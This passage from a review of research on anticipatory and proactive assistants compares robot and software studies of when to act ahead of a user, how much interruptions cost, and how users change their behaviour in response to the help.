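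When a user tries different build orders, the robot takes longer to start acting ahead, because it counts every past choice equally. Suppose she adds an axle after the floor in her first three carts, then adds the body after the floor in every later cart. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot needs six consistent carts instead of three before it fetches the welder early. It would start on the tenth cart, just as the experiment ended.

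Hoffman and Breazeal suggest giving recent choices more weight, but this helps only a little with so little data. If the robot multiplies its old counts by 0.8 before adding each new one, it starts one cart sooner. But the counts can never add up to more than five, so its estimate can't exceed 6/9, or 0.67, however reliable the user becomes. Telling people that the robot learns from them would probably have been more effective, and several participants said so.

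### Did it feel like teamwork?

All 32 people rated the robot from 1 to 7, and here the differences were clear.

| Statement | Reactive robot | Anticipatory robot | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot was important to the team's success | 4.9 | 6.4 | < 0.01 |
| The robot contributed to the fluency of the interaction | 4.1 | 5.7 | < 0.01 |
| The robot seemed committed to the team's success | 2.8 | 5.0 | < 0.005 |

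The groups didn't differ in how much they trusted the robot to do the right thing at the right time. Both averaged between 6 and 7, which makes sense because a robot that waits is slow but dependable. Several people who worked with the reactive robot complained, unprompted, that it didn't anticipate them. One wrote that it "seemed more like an assembly tool than a team member".

*Fluency* here means how well the two partners coordinate their actions. It can improve without the task getting much faster. No accepted measure of fluency existed, so Hoffman and Breazeal tried three after the experiment.

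| Measure | Reactive robot | Anticipatory robot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the time both were moving | 23% | 32% | p < 0.005 |
| Share of the time the person was idle | About the same | About the same | Not significant |
| Delay between the person's placing a part and the robot's using the tool, added up over a cart | 14.6 s | 10.4 s | p < 0.001 |

In the second half of each session, that last measure, called *functional delay*, was 14.4 seconds with the reactive robot and 6.8 with the anticipatory one. Average building time did not clearly improve, presumably because people went to get the next part while the robot fetched its tool. If so, the robot's early start removed a delay that was only partly holding them up, which would also explain why they were idle for about as long with either robot.

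The MIT Media Lab's project page, *Symon and The Factory*, lists idle time among the measures that differed between the groups. The journal article, which gives more detailed statistics, reports no significant difference in idle time, either on average or once people had settled into a routine.

When Hoffman later showed people videos of simulated teamwork, they found it more fluent when the person was idle for less time and the functional delay was shorter. The amount of simultaneous activity made no significant difference. In the 2023 experiment reported in *Physiological Indicators of Fluency and Engagement during Sequential and Simultaneous Modes*, 24 people sorted materials with a robot and found it more fluent to work at the same time than to take turns, mainly because they waited less. In the cart factory, functional delay changed a great deal and idle time didn't, so functional delay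 is the best candidate for what people noticed there.

Hoffman also developed a questionnaire to measure fluency. The HRI Scale Database's *Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports some support for the questionnaire's reliability and validity, but no test of whether the items group together as the scale assumes.

### Horvitz's rule for software

Software assistants must also choose between acting and waiting, but the consequences are different. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a prototype that offered to schedule appointments from messages in Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, a text classifier estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or arrange a meeting. LookOut could then do nothing, ask if she wanted help, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

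Horvitz gives each of four outcomes a utility. Write A for acting, G for the user's having the goal, and ¬ for "not". The expected utility of acting is

p · u(A, G) + (1 − p) · u(A, ¬G)

and that of doing nothing is

p · u(¬A, G) + (1 − p) · u(¬A, ¬G)

Acting is better than not acting when the probability that the user wants help is above c/(b + c), the same threshold as before. Here b = u(A, G) − u(¬A, G) is how much acting benefits a user who wants help, and c = u(¬A, ¬G) − u(A, ¬G) is how much it harms one who doesn't.

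Circumstances move the threshold by changing the four utilities. If the user is concentrating on something else, unwanted help does more harm, so c and the threshold both rise. On a large screen, an unwanted calendar window covers less of her work, so the threshold falls. It also falls when she is in a hurry, because going without help she wants is then worse for her.

The assistant can also ask the user before acting. An unwanted question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but asking is less useful than doing what the user wants. Asking is therefore typically best when the probability that the user wants the action falls in a middle range, with one threshold between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting. Users of LookOut could set both thresholds directly or enter utilities from which the program calculated them.

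LookOut could also limit the harm from a mistake by doing less. If it couldn't identify the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. The user has to find and correct a wrong appointment, but opening the calendar at the right week helps even when the program can't identify the day.

The timing of the offer was a separate problem. Horvitz recorded how long several people spent on a message before opening the calendar by hand, and found that the delay grew with the length of the message and then levelled off. LookOut used this pattern to delay its offer until the user had probably finished reading. Horvitz reports no experiment comparing people's work with and without LookOut, so the paper is better evidence for the reasoning behind the rule than for its benefits to users.

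### Waiting to learn more

The threshold rule compares acting now with leaving the next move to the user. An assistant can also watch for one more clue and then decide, which may be better even if its belief is already above the threshold.

Suppose acting ahead gains 10 points if the user is building a cart and loses 15 if she is building a trolley, so the threshold for acting is 0.6. The robot's belief in the cart is 0.73, and her next move will either raise it to 0.88 or lower it to 0.43, as in the earlier example. Acting now gains 3.2 points on average. Waiting for her next move, and acting only if it supports the cart, gains 4.6 on average before allowing for the delay. Waiting is better unless the delay reduces the 10-point gain from a correct action by more than about 2.4 points.

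This is the *option value* of waiting. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a general model where an assistant chooses whether to stay silent, ask a question, offer help or act. Option value is highest when the next clue is likely to be informative and will arrive soon. It disappears if the user's next move comes too late for help to be useful.

Tang and colleagues also keep permission separate from probability. In their model, the assistant records what the user has authorised, and only a verified statement from her can change that record. A user who has accepted fifty draft replies has given good evidence that she likes the drafts, but she hasn't agreed to let the assistant send them. In this model, no level of confidence makes up for missing permission, so the threshold rule applies only to actions the user has allowed.

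### What does an interruption cost?

In the cart factory, c is a walking distance. For an assistant that speaks to someone who is working, c includes lost concentration and irritation, which are much harder to measure. Tao An (2026), in *When Should the Agent Speak?*, surveys research on timing for always-on assistants, such as those in smart glasses. The survey is organised around the rule that an assistant should intervene only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost of interrupting. According to the survey, researchers modelled this cost carefully between 1999 and 2017, when assistants could do little after interrupting. A separate group of researchers built the capable assistants of 2024 to 2026. They hardly cite the earlier work and model only parts of the cost, such as false alarms, mental load, social awkwardness or computing time.

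Some papers don't specify how to value the disruption an interruption causes. In *Time and Space* (2026), an assistant gives a reminder when a deadline is near, the task is unfinished and the benefit of acting outweighs the disruption, but anyone using the rule has to supply values for both.

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, put a price on false alarms and missed help. Their assistant offers help when the probability that the user will accept it exceeds

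C_FA / (C_FA + p_need · C_FN)

where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm, C_FN the cost of missing a chance to help, and p_need the probability that she needs help. This is the basic rule with the saving scaled down when help may be unnecessary. If the two costs are equal and she certainly needs help, the threshold is 0.5. If there is only one chance in four that she needs it, the threshold is 0.8.

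On 233 recorded clips of people coding, writing and going about daily life, 23% of this assistant's offers were unwanted, compared with 50% for an earlier assistant built for the same test. Three language models classified the offers as wanted or unwanted. Their labels matched those of human volunteers 89% of the time on a sample, but none of the people in the clips received the offers.

The formula did much worse with poor probability estimates. When Fu and colleagues applied it to a model that they hadn't yet trained to estimate need and acceptance, it scored 70% on a measure that combines avoiding unwanted offers with making wanted ones, while a fixed threshold of 0.5 scored 81%. They attribute this to poor *calibration*, meaning that the model's probabilities didn't match how often the events happened. A designer who can't check calibration may be better off with a simple threshold chosen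 by trial. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that the formula gives missed help and false alarms fixed weights, although missed help matters more as a deadline approaches and a false alarm matters less when the user is visibly stuck.

Timing also affects how disruptive an interruption is. *When2Talk* (2026), a paper on assistants in cars, cites earlier findings that interruptions in the middle of an activity cause more errors, delay, annoyance and anxiety than interruptions between tasks. An offer that isn't worth making while the user is writing a paragraph may be worth making two minutes later, when she has finished it.

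Some questions also burden the user more than others. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) counts one point of burden for each question, up to one more if it is hard to read, and up to another if the assistant could have found the answer itself. People compared conversations with the same number of questions, and when they thought one took more effort, their choice matched this score 75% of the time. Limiting assistants to between one and three questions per task reduced the total burden by 36–73%, and they kept 86–94% of the task reward they earned without a limit. A filter that weighed the information expected from each question against a fixed penalty did not reduce the burden. The users were simulated, so it is still unknown how much effort a real person would spend to recover the lost reward.

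A system that learned the right moment from experience wouldn't need these values set by hand, but An finds no validated outcome to train it on. Knowing whether the user accepted an offer, which is what acceptance filters in code editors predict, doesn't show whether the interruption left her better off. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) notes that test sets usually mark a single moment as the correct one to speak, often in invented conversations, although several moments might suit the user equally well.

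A mobile health app that encourages walking can decide at random whether to send a prompt at each opportunity, then measure how far the person walks in the next half hour. The difference between walking with and without a prompt gives an estimate of the prompt's effect, which the app can learn from. An assistant that helps with whatever its user is doing has no equivalent measure. An proposed a benchmark that includes an explicit penalty for interruptions, and tested its scoring on 131.5 hours of labelled material. The scores distinguished between several simple policies, but this doesn't show that a higher-scoring policy would leave users better off.

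## Experiments with robots that anticipate people

Researchers can time a task that people share with a robot, then ask them what it was like to work with. In the simulated cart factory, the anticipatory robot got better ratings but did not clearly shorten average building times. Later experiments with physical robots found clearer time savings, but also some drawbacks that task times don't measure.

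### Learning a routine and following a glance

Hoffman and Breazeal (2010), in *Effects of anticipatory perceptual simulation on practiced human-robot tasks*, tested a robotic desk lamp with a motorised arm. Three boards stood around it, each with four small doors that hid the names of colours. Participants opened the doors in a set order and had to get the lamp to shine the right colour on the right board by holding a hand near the board, saying "Go" and naming the colour. Each person repeated a sequence of eight of these steps ten times, as fast as possible, then did the same with another sequence.

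The lamp predicts the next board from the last three steps, but it never moves on the prediction alone. The prediction reduces how much evidence the lamp needs from its sensors. If a board has probability p of coming next, the lamp adds a bias of

p · (p + 0.4)

to its reading of the hand's position. A board with a probability of 0.9 therefore gets about seven times the bias of one with 0.25. In a simple three-board routine, the hand at first had to come within about 20 cm of a board before the lamp responded. After eight consistent repetitions, 60 cm was enough. The lamp also learns which colour goes with which position, and can eventually change colour without being told.

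Eighteen people worked with this anticipatory lamp, and 15 worked with a reactive version that had both kinds of learning switched off. Among participants with complete records, the total time averaged 1,196 seconds with the anticipatory lamp, 15% less than the 1,402 seconds with the reactive one (p < 0.05). The difference grew with practice, and in the second half of each round, sequences took 25% less time with the anticipatory lamp (p < 0.001).

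People's hands were still for 36% of the time with the anticipatory lamp and 46% with the reactive one. In the second half, the anticipatory lamp's delay before moving was 1.5 seconds, compared with 4.1 for the reactive lamp. The delay result needs some caution because the printed standard deviations are far too large to fit the reported significance. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the teamwork more fluent with the anticipatory lamp (5.9 against 5.0) and the robot's contribution higher (4.0 against 2.9). Their trust in the two lamps did not differ significantly.

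A robot can also predict what a person will do without relying on a routine, if the person shows early signs of it. *Anticipatory Robot Control for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (Huang and Mutlu, 2016) describes an experiment that used people's eye movements. Twenty-four participants wore eye-tracking glasses and ordered a smoothie from each of two versions of a robot arm, naming five fruits one at a time from a menu of 12. The reactive version moved only after each spoken request.

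The anticipatory version used a classifier trained on 276 exchanges between people making sandwiches. Its inputs were how often the customer had glanced at each item, how long the first glance lasted, the total looking time and which item they looked at last. Once the classifier's confidence passed 0.43, the arm moved part of the way towards the predicted fruit, and it went further as confidence rose. It didn't grasp anything until the customer spoke.

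After a request, this robot grasped the fruit in 6.3 seconds on average, compared with 8.8 for the reactive version (p < 0.001), although only 56% of its predictions were right. It averaged 5.4 seconds when its prediction was right and 7.4 when it was wrong. Many wrong predictions were for a fruit next to the requested one, so the arm was already close. With the other wrong predictions, the robot averaged 8.1 seconds, still faster than the reactive version, perhaps because the arm had already left its resting position.

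Under the threshold rule, the robot could move on weak evidence because a wrong guess did not increase grasping time. A robot fetching tools from opposite sides of a workshop would not have this advantage.

### Was the fastest strategy also the preferred one?

Eight of the smoothie customers said they preferred the anticipatory robot, mostly because it seemed efficient, and two preferred the reactive one. One of the two found it "freaky" that the arm responded to their gaze. The other disliked seeing the arm start moving in the wrong direction, a drawback that the grasping times don't measure.

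A 2015 study of a robot handing over dishes showed more clearly that people don't always prefer the fastest approach. Huang, Cakmak and Mutlu, in *Adaptive Coordination Strategies for Human-Robot Handovers*, first watched eight pairs of people unload a dish rack. When the receiver also had a puzzle to solve, the giver slowed down or paused, most often while holding the next dish close to their body.

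Huang and colleagues then built a robot that does something similar. It tracks the receiver's joints with a camera and classifies what the receiver is doing. People without a puzzle took an average of 1.36 seconds to carry a dish away and put it down. If the receiver takes longer than this, the robot slows its movement and then waits. They compared this adaptive robot with two simpler ones. The proactive robot fetched the next dish immediately and held it out whether or not the receiver was ready, and the reactive robot waited until the receiver was idle before fetching the next dish.

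Twenty-four people worked with all three robots, with and without an arithmetic problem attached to each dish. Without the problems, the robots did equally well on every measure. People could put a dish away faster than the robot could fetch the next one, so there was little reason for the robots to wait.

When people had problems to solve, teams performed best with the proactive robot, second best with the adaptive robot and worst with the reactive robot. But people found the proactive robot less fluent, intelligent, aware and patient than the other two, which they rated about equally. One participant described the stress of holding a plate while still working on the sum, and feeling that they had to take the next plate.

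The adaptive robot therefore recovered some of the lost time without measurably lower ratings. The study also weakens the case for using people's idle time to measure fluency. Hoffman's video study had supported that measure, but in this study people found the robot that gave them the least idle time to be the least fluent to work with.

Another experiment, in 2016, found that people did prefer the most active robot. In *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution*, Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues had 18 people arrange objects on trays with a two-armed robot. In one condition, the robot helped only when the person said "Robot, can you help me?" In another, it helped when progress was slower than expected. In the third, it acted whenever it could take a useful step that didn't conflict with what the person was doing.

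People worked most fluently with the third version and preferred it. Their second choice was the version they had to ask for help, although it took longer and left them idle more of the time than the version that stepped in when they were slow. They seem to have been willing to give up some speed for control over when the robot acted, but not the larger benefit of a robot that kept working.

The difference between the two studies may come from what the robot's early action required of the person. In the tray task, the robot could place an object without anyone's help, but in the dish task, every early move ended with the robot holding out a plate to someone who was busy. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

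In the lamp study, several people who worked with the anticipatory lamp criticised their own performance in open comments. One worried about slowing their teammate down, and another wrote "I am obsolete". Users of the reactive lamp made no similar comments and tended to blame the robot instead. A coder who didn't know which lamp each comment referred to found the same pattern, though there were only 54 comments.

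Hoffman and Breazeal suggest that a partner who visibly improves puts pressure on the person. The lamp may also have drawn attention to people's mistakes, because when someone reached for the wrong board, it often started towards the correct one before following their hand. But some people found its anticipation a relief. Hoffman and Breazeal's earlier report on the experiment, *Anticipatory Perceptual Simulation for Human-Robot Joint Practice* (2008), quotes a participant who relaxed when the lamp did what they were about to ask for.

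### Letting the user overrule the robot

Two newer systems act ahead of the user but let the user easily stop or redirect them. *ProVox* (Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to plan a robot arm's actions. Before the task, the user writes down the goal and can teach the robot new commands, such as "pack", by combining simpler ones. After each action, the system uses the language model to choose the next step toward that goal. The robot then proposes the step aloud and on a display, for example putting the hand sanitiser in the bag, and doesn't move until the user agrees.

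Nine people packed three lunch bags with this robot while they made the sandwiches themselves. They did the same with an earlier system, which waits for instructions but lets users teach it commands during the task. Packing took an average of 11.6 minutes with ProVox and 19.0 minutes with the earlier system. People also rated ProVox significantly easier to use and more helpful. It seems that 31.9% of the plans started with a proposal from the robot, and people spent 19% less time giving instructions.

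Asking for confirmation works when the next step is a separate action, but two partners carrying a box can't stop to discuss every change of direction. Yang and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Learning from Humans for Proactive Assistance in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport*, let the user correct the robot by pushing or pulling the object. Their robot adds two velocities:

v_target = v_predicted + v_push

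The first comes from a neural network trained on recordings of 31 pairs of people carrying a stretcher-like object. It uses the last three seconds of the object's motion and the planned route to predict how a human pair would move the object over the next second. The second comes from the force the user applies. A steady force w, after filtering, eventually adds a velocity of w/D, where D is a damping constant. For movement in a straight line, D is 25, so a steady force of 10 newtons adds 0.4 metres per second.

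Six people from the researchers' own group each carried a storage box through a series of turns 18 times, for 108 trials. Yang and Mavrogiannis compared the learned predictor with two alternatives that responded to pushes in the same way. One set v_predicted to zero, so the robot only complied with pushes. The other used model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short stretch of motion ahead. Its hand-designed objective rewarded following the route, moving smoothly and progressing towards the goal.

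| Controller | Time (s) | Average force (N) | Interaction work (J) | Average acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant only | 20.1 | 13.4 | 115.4 | 0.50 |
| Model predictive control | 18.8 | 9.3 | 59.2 | 0.84 |
| Learned predictor | 17.5 | 8.2 | 47.1 | 0.84 |

The learned predictor was fastest and needed the least effort, but its average acceleration was 67% higher than the compliant controller's. Smooth motion was one of the goals for the system, and it would matter when carrying fragile objects. Yang and Mavrogiannis think part of the increase came from changing direction faster on curves.

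The box also oscillated. The soft suction cups that held it could produce false force readings, and filtering those readings delayed the robot's response. The predictor took the box's recent motion as input, including the wobble, which may have reinforced the oscillation. The box oscillated under model predictive control too, so learning from human pairs was not the specific cause. Each of these two controllers lost its grip on the box once in 36 trials, after such an oscillation, while the compliant controller never lost its grip.

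### Where the time savings came from

The percentages below aren't directly comparable, because the smoothie study timed only the interval between a request and a grasp, while the others timed whole tasks.

| Study | People | Basis for prediction | Waiting or compliant robot | Anticipatory robot | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and Breazeal | 33 | Last three steps of a routine | 1,402 s | 1,196 s | 15% |
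| Huang and Mutlu | 24 | Gaze | 8.8 s | 6.3 s | 29% |
| Grannen and colleagues | 9 | Stated goal and actions so far | 19.0 min | 11.6 min | 39% |
| Yang and Mavrogiannis | 6 | Recent motion and planned route | 20.1 s | 17.5 s | 13% |

The lamp improved with repetition because it based its predictions on the person's own earlier attempts. Final times were lowest in the round with only one colour per board, which gave both the lamp and the person less to learn. The smoothie robot saved time from the first order because it had learned from other people and had a new cue for each request. However, it depended on people looking at the fruit before they asked for it, and in 26 of its 53 errors the eye tracker recorded no glance at the requested fruit.

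Starting early can also save more time when the robot is slow. The smoothie arm took almost nine seconds to reach and grasp a fruit. A robot that did this in one second could save at most one second by starting early, however good its predictions were.

In the transport task, the neural network's predictions were useful mostly for turning. Assuming that the box would keep its current velocity predicted its straight-line movement about as well as the network did, but was worse at predicting rotation. This fits with the trials, where the compliant robot tended to get stuck in corners and the user had to manoeuvre it out.

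These patterns come from different robots and tasks. The dish study is the clearest exception, because it changed the person's workload but kept the robot and the basic job the same.

### How much did the comparison robot matter?

Comparing anticipation with a weak baseline overstates its benefit. The compliant transport robot does not move forward on its own, so the user has to apply at least 11 newtons (25 × 0.445) constantly to maintain its average speed of 0.445 metres per second. Any controller that drives the robot toward the goal would reduce that effort.

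Model predictive control, which used no model of how people carry things, accounted for half of the 2.6 seconds saved by the learned predictor and 82% of the reduction in work. Without this comparison, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from the learned predictor.

The lamp study has no such intermediate version. Users of the reactive lamp had to give the same spoken commands on every repetition, so some of the saving probably came from no longer having to name the colour. Testing a lamp that learned the colours but waited for the hand would have shown how much of the saving came from this.

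ProVox combines even more changes. Its users stated their goal and taught it commands before timing began, which took an average of 5.6 minutes. Including that time raises the total to 17.2 minutes and reduces the saving from 39% to 9%. Grannen and colleagues point out that the set-up time doesn't grow with the length of the task. If the saving is the same for every bag, the total time saved exceeds the set-up time during the third bag.

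In a separate test, 26 people gave the language model a goal and a set of commands for bagging groceries. It proposed an average of 9.0 helpful actions when it had both, 3.9 with only the goal, 2.8 with only the commands, and 0.4 with neither. The model's general knowledge was of little use until someone told it what they wanted. The lunch-bag study didn't include a robot that had the same personal set-up but waited for instructions, so it can't show how much of the saving came from acting ahead.

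### Small groups and single sessions

People tended to trust ProVox more than the earlier system, but the difference wasn't significant. A study of this size could easily miss a moderate effect, because with nine people who each try two robots, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.1 times the spread of individual differences. The transport results come from six members of the group that built the robot. Yang and Mavrogiannis call the experiment a pilot, and report neither significance tests nor user ratings. A larger study of users' opinions is under way.

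Hoffman and Breazeal wondered whether people who trust an anticipatory robot would supervise it less. They also worried that the lamp could rely so heavily on a routine that it missed an unexpected event, so they always required some confirmation from its sensors. Short sessions with ten repetitions of a fixed sequence are a weak test of either concern.

It is also unclear whether the discomfort would last, since the dish study took about 50 minutes and people rated each robot after rounds of only six dishes. Someone who felt rushed by the proactive robot might learn to let it hold the plate until they were ready, or might stop using it.

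## How users change in response to an assistant

An assistant often learns a user's habits from records of what she did without it, and those habits can change as soon as it starts to help. Participants in the cart factory, for instance, varied their building order partly to see what the robot would do.

Suppose a household robot has learned that a user carries a cereal bowl to the dining table at ten past eight. One morning, before she does, the robot puts the bowl on the kitchen counter. She may carry the bowl to the table, put it back in the cupboard or eat at the counter. The robot can't predict which from its records, because they were made when she was alone and only she moved the bowls.

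A user may also find something better to do with the time an assistant saves her. Patel and Chernova imagine a busy user who always makes scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns. If the robot takes over the toast and hash browns, she may have time to make a vegetable omelette, but a robot that has learned only from her old breakfasts won't have the vegetables ready.

*Distribution shift* is a mismatch between a system's training data and the situations it encounters later. Here, the assistant causes the shift because its help changes what users do. *Offline evaluation* can't detect this shift because it scores the assistant against a fixed record of what users did without it. In *closed-loop evaluation*, a real or simulated user responds to what the assistant does, so evaluators can observe the shift. Patel and Chernova compared the two methods in a September 2026 study.

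### What counts as help

The study starts from the value of a completed goal, v(g, s, h). This depends on the goal g, the state of the home s, and a hidden state h that covers things like hunger and tiredness. A cooked meal is worth more to someone who is hungry. V is the total value of all the goals completed, C_H the total cost of the user's actions, and C_R the cost of the robot's. The robot's aim, described earlier, is to maximize

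V − C_H − C_R

although C_R is usually small enough to ignore. To measure what the robot contributes, Patel and Chernova compare the day with the one the user would have had without it:

ΔV − ΔC

where ΔV is the change in value and ΔC the change in combined cost. If the robot saves her six minutes of fetching but she spends two minutes looking for a bowl it has misplaced, ΔC is minus four minutes. If she uses those four minutes to water plants that would otherwise have died, ΔV goes up as well.

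They then divide assistance into three levels by what the robot knows. At the lowest level, mentioned earlier, the robot knows both the user's goal and her policy. In *collaborative proactive assistance*, it knows the goal but has to learn how she pursues it, as the cart-building robot did. In *unprompted proactive assistance*, it knows neither. The experiments cover this last level, the only one at which the user doesn't have to think about what to delegate.

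### Three simulated households

The simulation covers several weeks in three households, with routines based on patterns that online workers supplied. Every action moves an object, and the robot tries to put things where the user will want them next.

Patel and Chernova built two kinds of simulated user. The scripted user keeps to her original schedule, but skips any move the robot has already made and fetches objects from wherever it left them. The other user is simulated by a language model, GPT-4o mini, which has her planned moves for the next two hours. After each unexpected robot action, the model decides whether to leave the object where it is, put it back or carry it to where she will need it.

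They tested two existing methods, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, which learn routines and predict where objects will go next. The score is F1, which in closed loop is

F1 = 2S / (2S + E + M)

where S is the number of moves the robot saved the user, E the number of moves she made to undo or correct its actions, and M the number she made as usual. Offline, SLaTe-PRO scored 0.634 and STREAK 0.677. With the scripted user, they fell to 0.264 and 0.296, and with the language-model user to 0.216 and 0.002.

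The next table gives results as percentages of the moves the user would have made alone. "Net saved" is the number of moves the robot spared the user minus the number she made to undo its actions. "Disrupted" moves are those she still made but from the wrong starting place. The oracle is a robot that knows every future move and acts one time step ahead. GAP is Patel and Chernova's own method, and the plain language model is GPT-4o mini predicting the next moves from up to 14 days of records.

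| Method | Net saved, language-model user | Disrupted, language-model user | Net saved, scripted user | Disrupted, scripted user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1 | 18.1 | 16.6 | 11.8 |
| STREAK | −159.9 | 10.6 | 20.3 | 48.3 |
| Plain language model | −174.5 | 62.1 | 19.5 | 25.2 |
| GAP | 17.7 | 11.7 | 30.8 | 10.1 |
| Oracle | 44.4 | 8.2 | 51.3 | 8.8 |

With STREAK, the language-model user made about 2.6 times as many moves as she would have with no robot, even after the researchers limited STREAK to two actions per time step. STREAK looks much better with the scripted user, but she never puts anything back, so her net saving can't go below zero.

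The oracle has perfect foresight but saves only about half of the moves, because users often make several within one ten-minute step. In the closed loop with the language-model user, its F1 score was 0.617, lower than STREAK's offline score of 0.677. Some of the fall in F1 therefore comes from the harder test rather than from users changing their behaviour, but the fall is far too large for the test to explain all of it.

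The study used a language model to simulate users, with instructions to minimize its own effort and a handful of worked examples of when to undo the robot's actions. Real users might not mind a bowl in an odd place, or they might switch the robot off after the second morning. The simulated users also couldn't take up new goals, so the omelette problem never arose and ΔV stayed near zero. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so the plain language model's result is weak evidence of how current models would do.

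The study also assumes that every move takes the same effort, whether the user carries a spoon or a cooking pot. A disrupted move takes extra effort, but nobody knows how much, which is why Patel and Chernova report disruptions separately. As a rough estimate from the table, GAP does more good than harm with the language-model user as long as each disruption adds less effort than about 1.5 ordinary moves (17.7/11.7). For SLaTe-PRO, the limit is about 0.1, so it would probably be a nuisance in a home where people have to hunt for things.

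### Errors that feed on themselves

Every five days, each method retrained on all past data, including the robot's own moves. This can make the robot's guess look like the user's habit. Suppose that in the first five days a user takes the newspaper to the sofa three times and to the table twice. The robot estimates a 60% chance of the sofa and takes the paper there on each of the next five days. If she reads it wherever the robot puts it, the newspaper has now gone to the sofa on eight of the ten days. The robot's estimate rises to 80%, although her preference hasn't changed.

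If she does carry it to the table on two of those days, the log gains two table moves and the robot's five sofa moves. The estimate is then 8 out of 12, or 67%, which is still too high.

Leaving the moves she rejected out of the log corrects the estimate in the newspaper example, returning it to 6 out of 10. But when Patel and Chernova tried this with the scripted user, net savings dropped by 14.3 percentage points and disrupted moves rose by 19.1. They suspect that the cleaned records no longer resembled the home the robot was working in. A log without the robot's mistakes contains no example of what the user does when she finds the paper in the wrong place.

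The researchers also ran a version in which the robot only watched until the last five days, to separate the effect of retraining from the effect of meeting an unfamiliar home. SLaTe-PRO saved 24.2% of moves this way, compared with 16.6% when it acted and retrained throughout. STREAK saved only 0.4% this way but 20.3% when it acted and retrained throughout, so retraining on its own actions doesn't always make a robot worse. STREAK was designed to keep learning as household routines drift, and some practice with the changes it caused apparently helped.

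They also offer a simple model of how errors compound. The robot makes a mistake with probability ε₀ at each step, and every mistake raises that probability by k, because it leaves the home looking less like the training data. The robot gets everything wrong after

(1 − ε₀) / k

mistakes. If it starts at 10% and each mistake adds one percentage point, this takes 90 mistakes. Their theorem gives a 95% chance that it will have happened by about step 1,350. The average under the same assumptions is much sooner, at around 235 steps, because the mistakes come faster as they accumulate.

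However, the model assumes that conditions never improve. When a user puts a bowl back in the cupboard, the home returns to a state the robot knows. The theorem is therefore best read as a warning about a robot that nobody corrects.

### How GAP recovers

GAP (short for grounding, anticipation and planning) keeps the user's goals separate from the moves that serve them. A language model sorts the logged moves into goals such as "cereal or oatmeal breakfast". For each goal, the system builds a graph of the steps the user takes, with their usual order and timing. It tracks which goals the user may be pursuing now and predicts which will come next. A planner proposes moves based on both the current and predicted goals.

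When the robot puts the bowl on the table, GAP can mark that step as done and go on to the milk. It can still recognize the activity as breakfast, even though no recorded breakfast began with the bowl already there. By contrast, a method that predicts movements directly has to handle a sequence that doesn't appear in its data.

GAP also learns from rejection. If the user undoes a placement, GAP is less likely to repeat it that day and lowers its estimate of how often the user accepts that object in that place. It also changes how early it may move an object. The limit starts at 30 minutes. Each success adds 1.7 minutes and each reversal subtracts 3.3, so the limit stops growing when about one placement in three fails. That is a lot of failures for a household to live with, and it follows from a target the designers set rather than from anything users told them.

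GAP saved 40% as many moves as the oracle with the language-model user and 60% as many with the scripted user. Its results were consistent across the three households, while STREAK's varied widely. A quarter to a third of GAP's actions prepared for goals the user hadn't started on, and these were right less often than its help with current goals (53% against 62% with the language-model user). Patel and Chernova compared whole systems, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from reasoning about goals and how much from not repeating a rejected move.

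### Leading or following

GAP adapts to the user but doesn't model whether she might adapt to it. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that estimates how willing the user is to adapt. She steers a robot arm with a joystick towards one of two bottles, but the robot has reason to prefer the other, perhaps because hers is too heavy.

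Her *adaptability*, α, is the probability that she switches to the robot's plan once she recognises it. She can only judge the plan from what the arm has just done, so the chance that she switches to plan m in the next step is

α · P(m | the robot's recent moves)

An arm that moves straight ahead could be going to either bottle, which gives her little reason to change her mind.

The robot starts with equal probabilities for the user's adaptability, α, being 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, an average of 0.5. Suppose the robot moves clearly to the right and the user keeps pushing left. A user with adaptability α does this with probability 1 − α, so low values become more likely and the average drops to 0.25. If she refuses again, the average falls to 0.17. If she had followed the robot the first time, the average would have risen to 0.75.

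The robot weighs this estimate against the points it would lose by disagreeing with her. It earns 11 points for reaching its preferred bottle and 10 for reaching the other, but loses up to 0.32 for every step in which the two visibly disagree. The extra point therefore offsets about three steps of disagreement. The robot will lead if it predicts that she will give way by then, and will otherwise follow.

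Some tasks don't need this penalty. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes a person and a robot carrying a table, which they can turn clockwise or anticlockwise. If they push in opposite directions with equal force, the table doesn't move, so even a robot designed only to finish quickly has to give in to a stubborn partner. In the joystick task, only the robot moves the arm, so without the penalty it would ignore the user completely. The size of the penalty, which the designer chooses, therefore determines how much influence the user has.

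Fifty-one people each made three attempts with one of three robots: one that was mutually adaptive, one that followed the person, and one that always went to its own choice of bottle. Each person first said which bottle they wanted, and the experimenters set the robot to prefer the other one. On the last attempt, nine of the 16 people with the mutually adaptive robot guided it to the bottle they hadn't originally chosen. Only two of the 17 people whose robot followed them changed bottles at any point.

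People trusted the adaptive robot more than the unyielding one (p = 0.010), and their trust in the adaptive robot did not differ significantly from trust in the one that followed. The groups were too small for this second result to show that leading didn't reduce trust. The experimenters warned the groups with the adaptive and following robots that the robot "has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, but they don't report warning the group with the unyielding robot, so surprise may explain some of the lower trust in it.

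The robot's bottle was also better only because of the scoring. The experiment shows that many people will give way to a robot that insists a little, but not that doing so left them better off.

### Letting the user predict the robot

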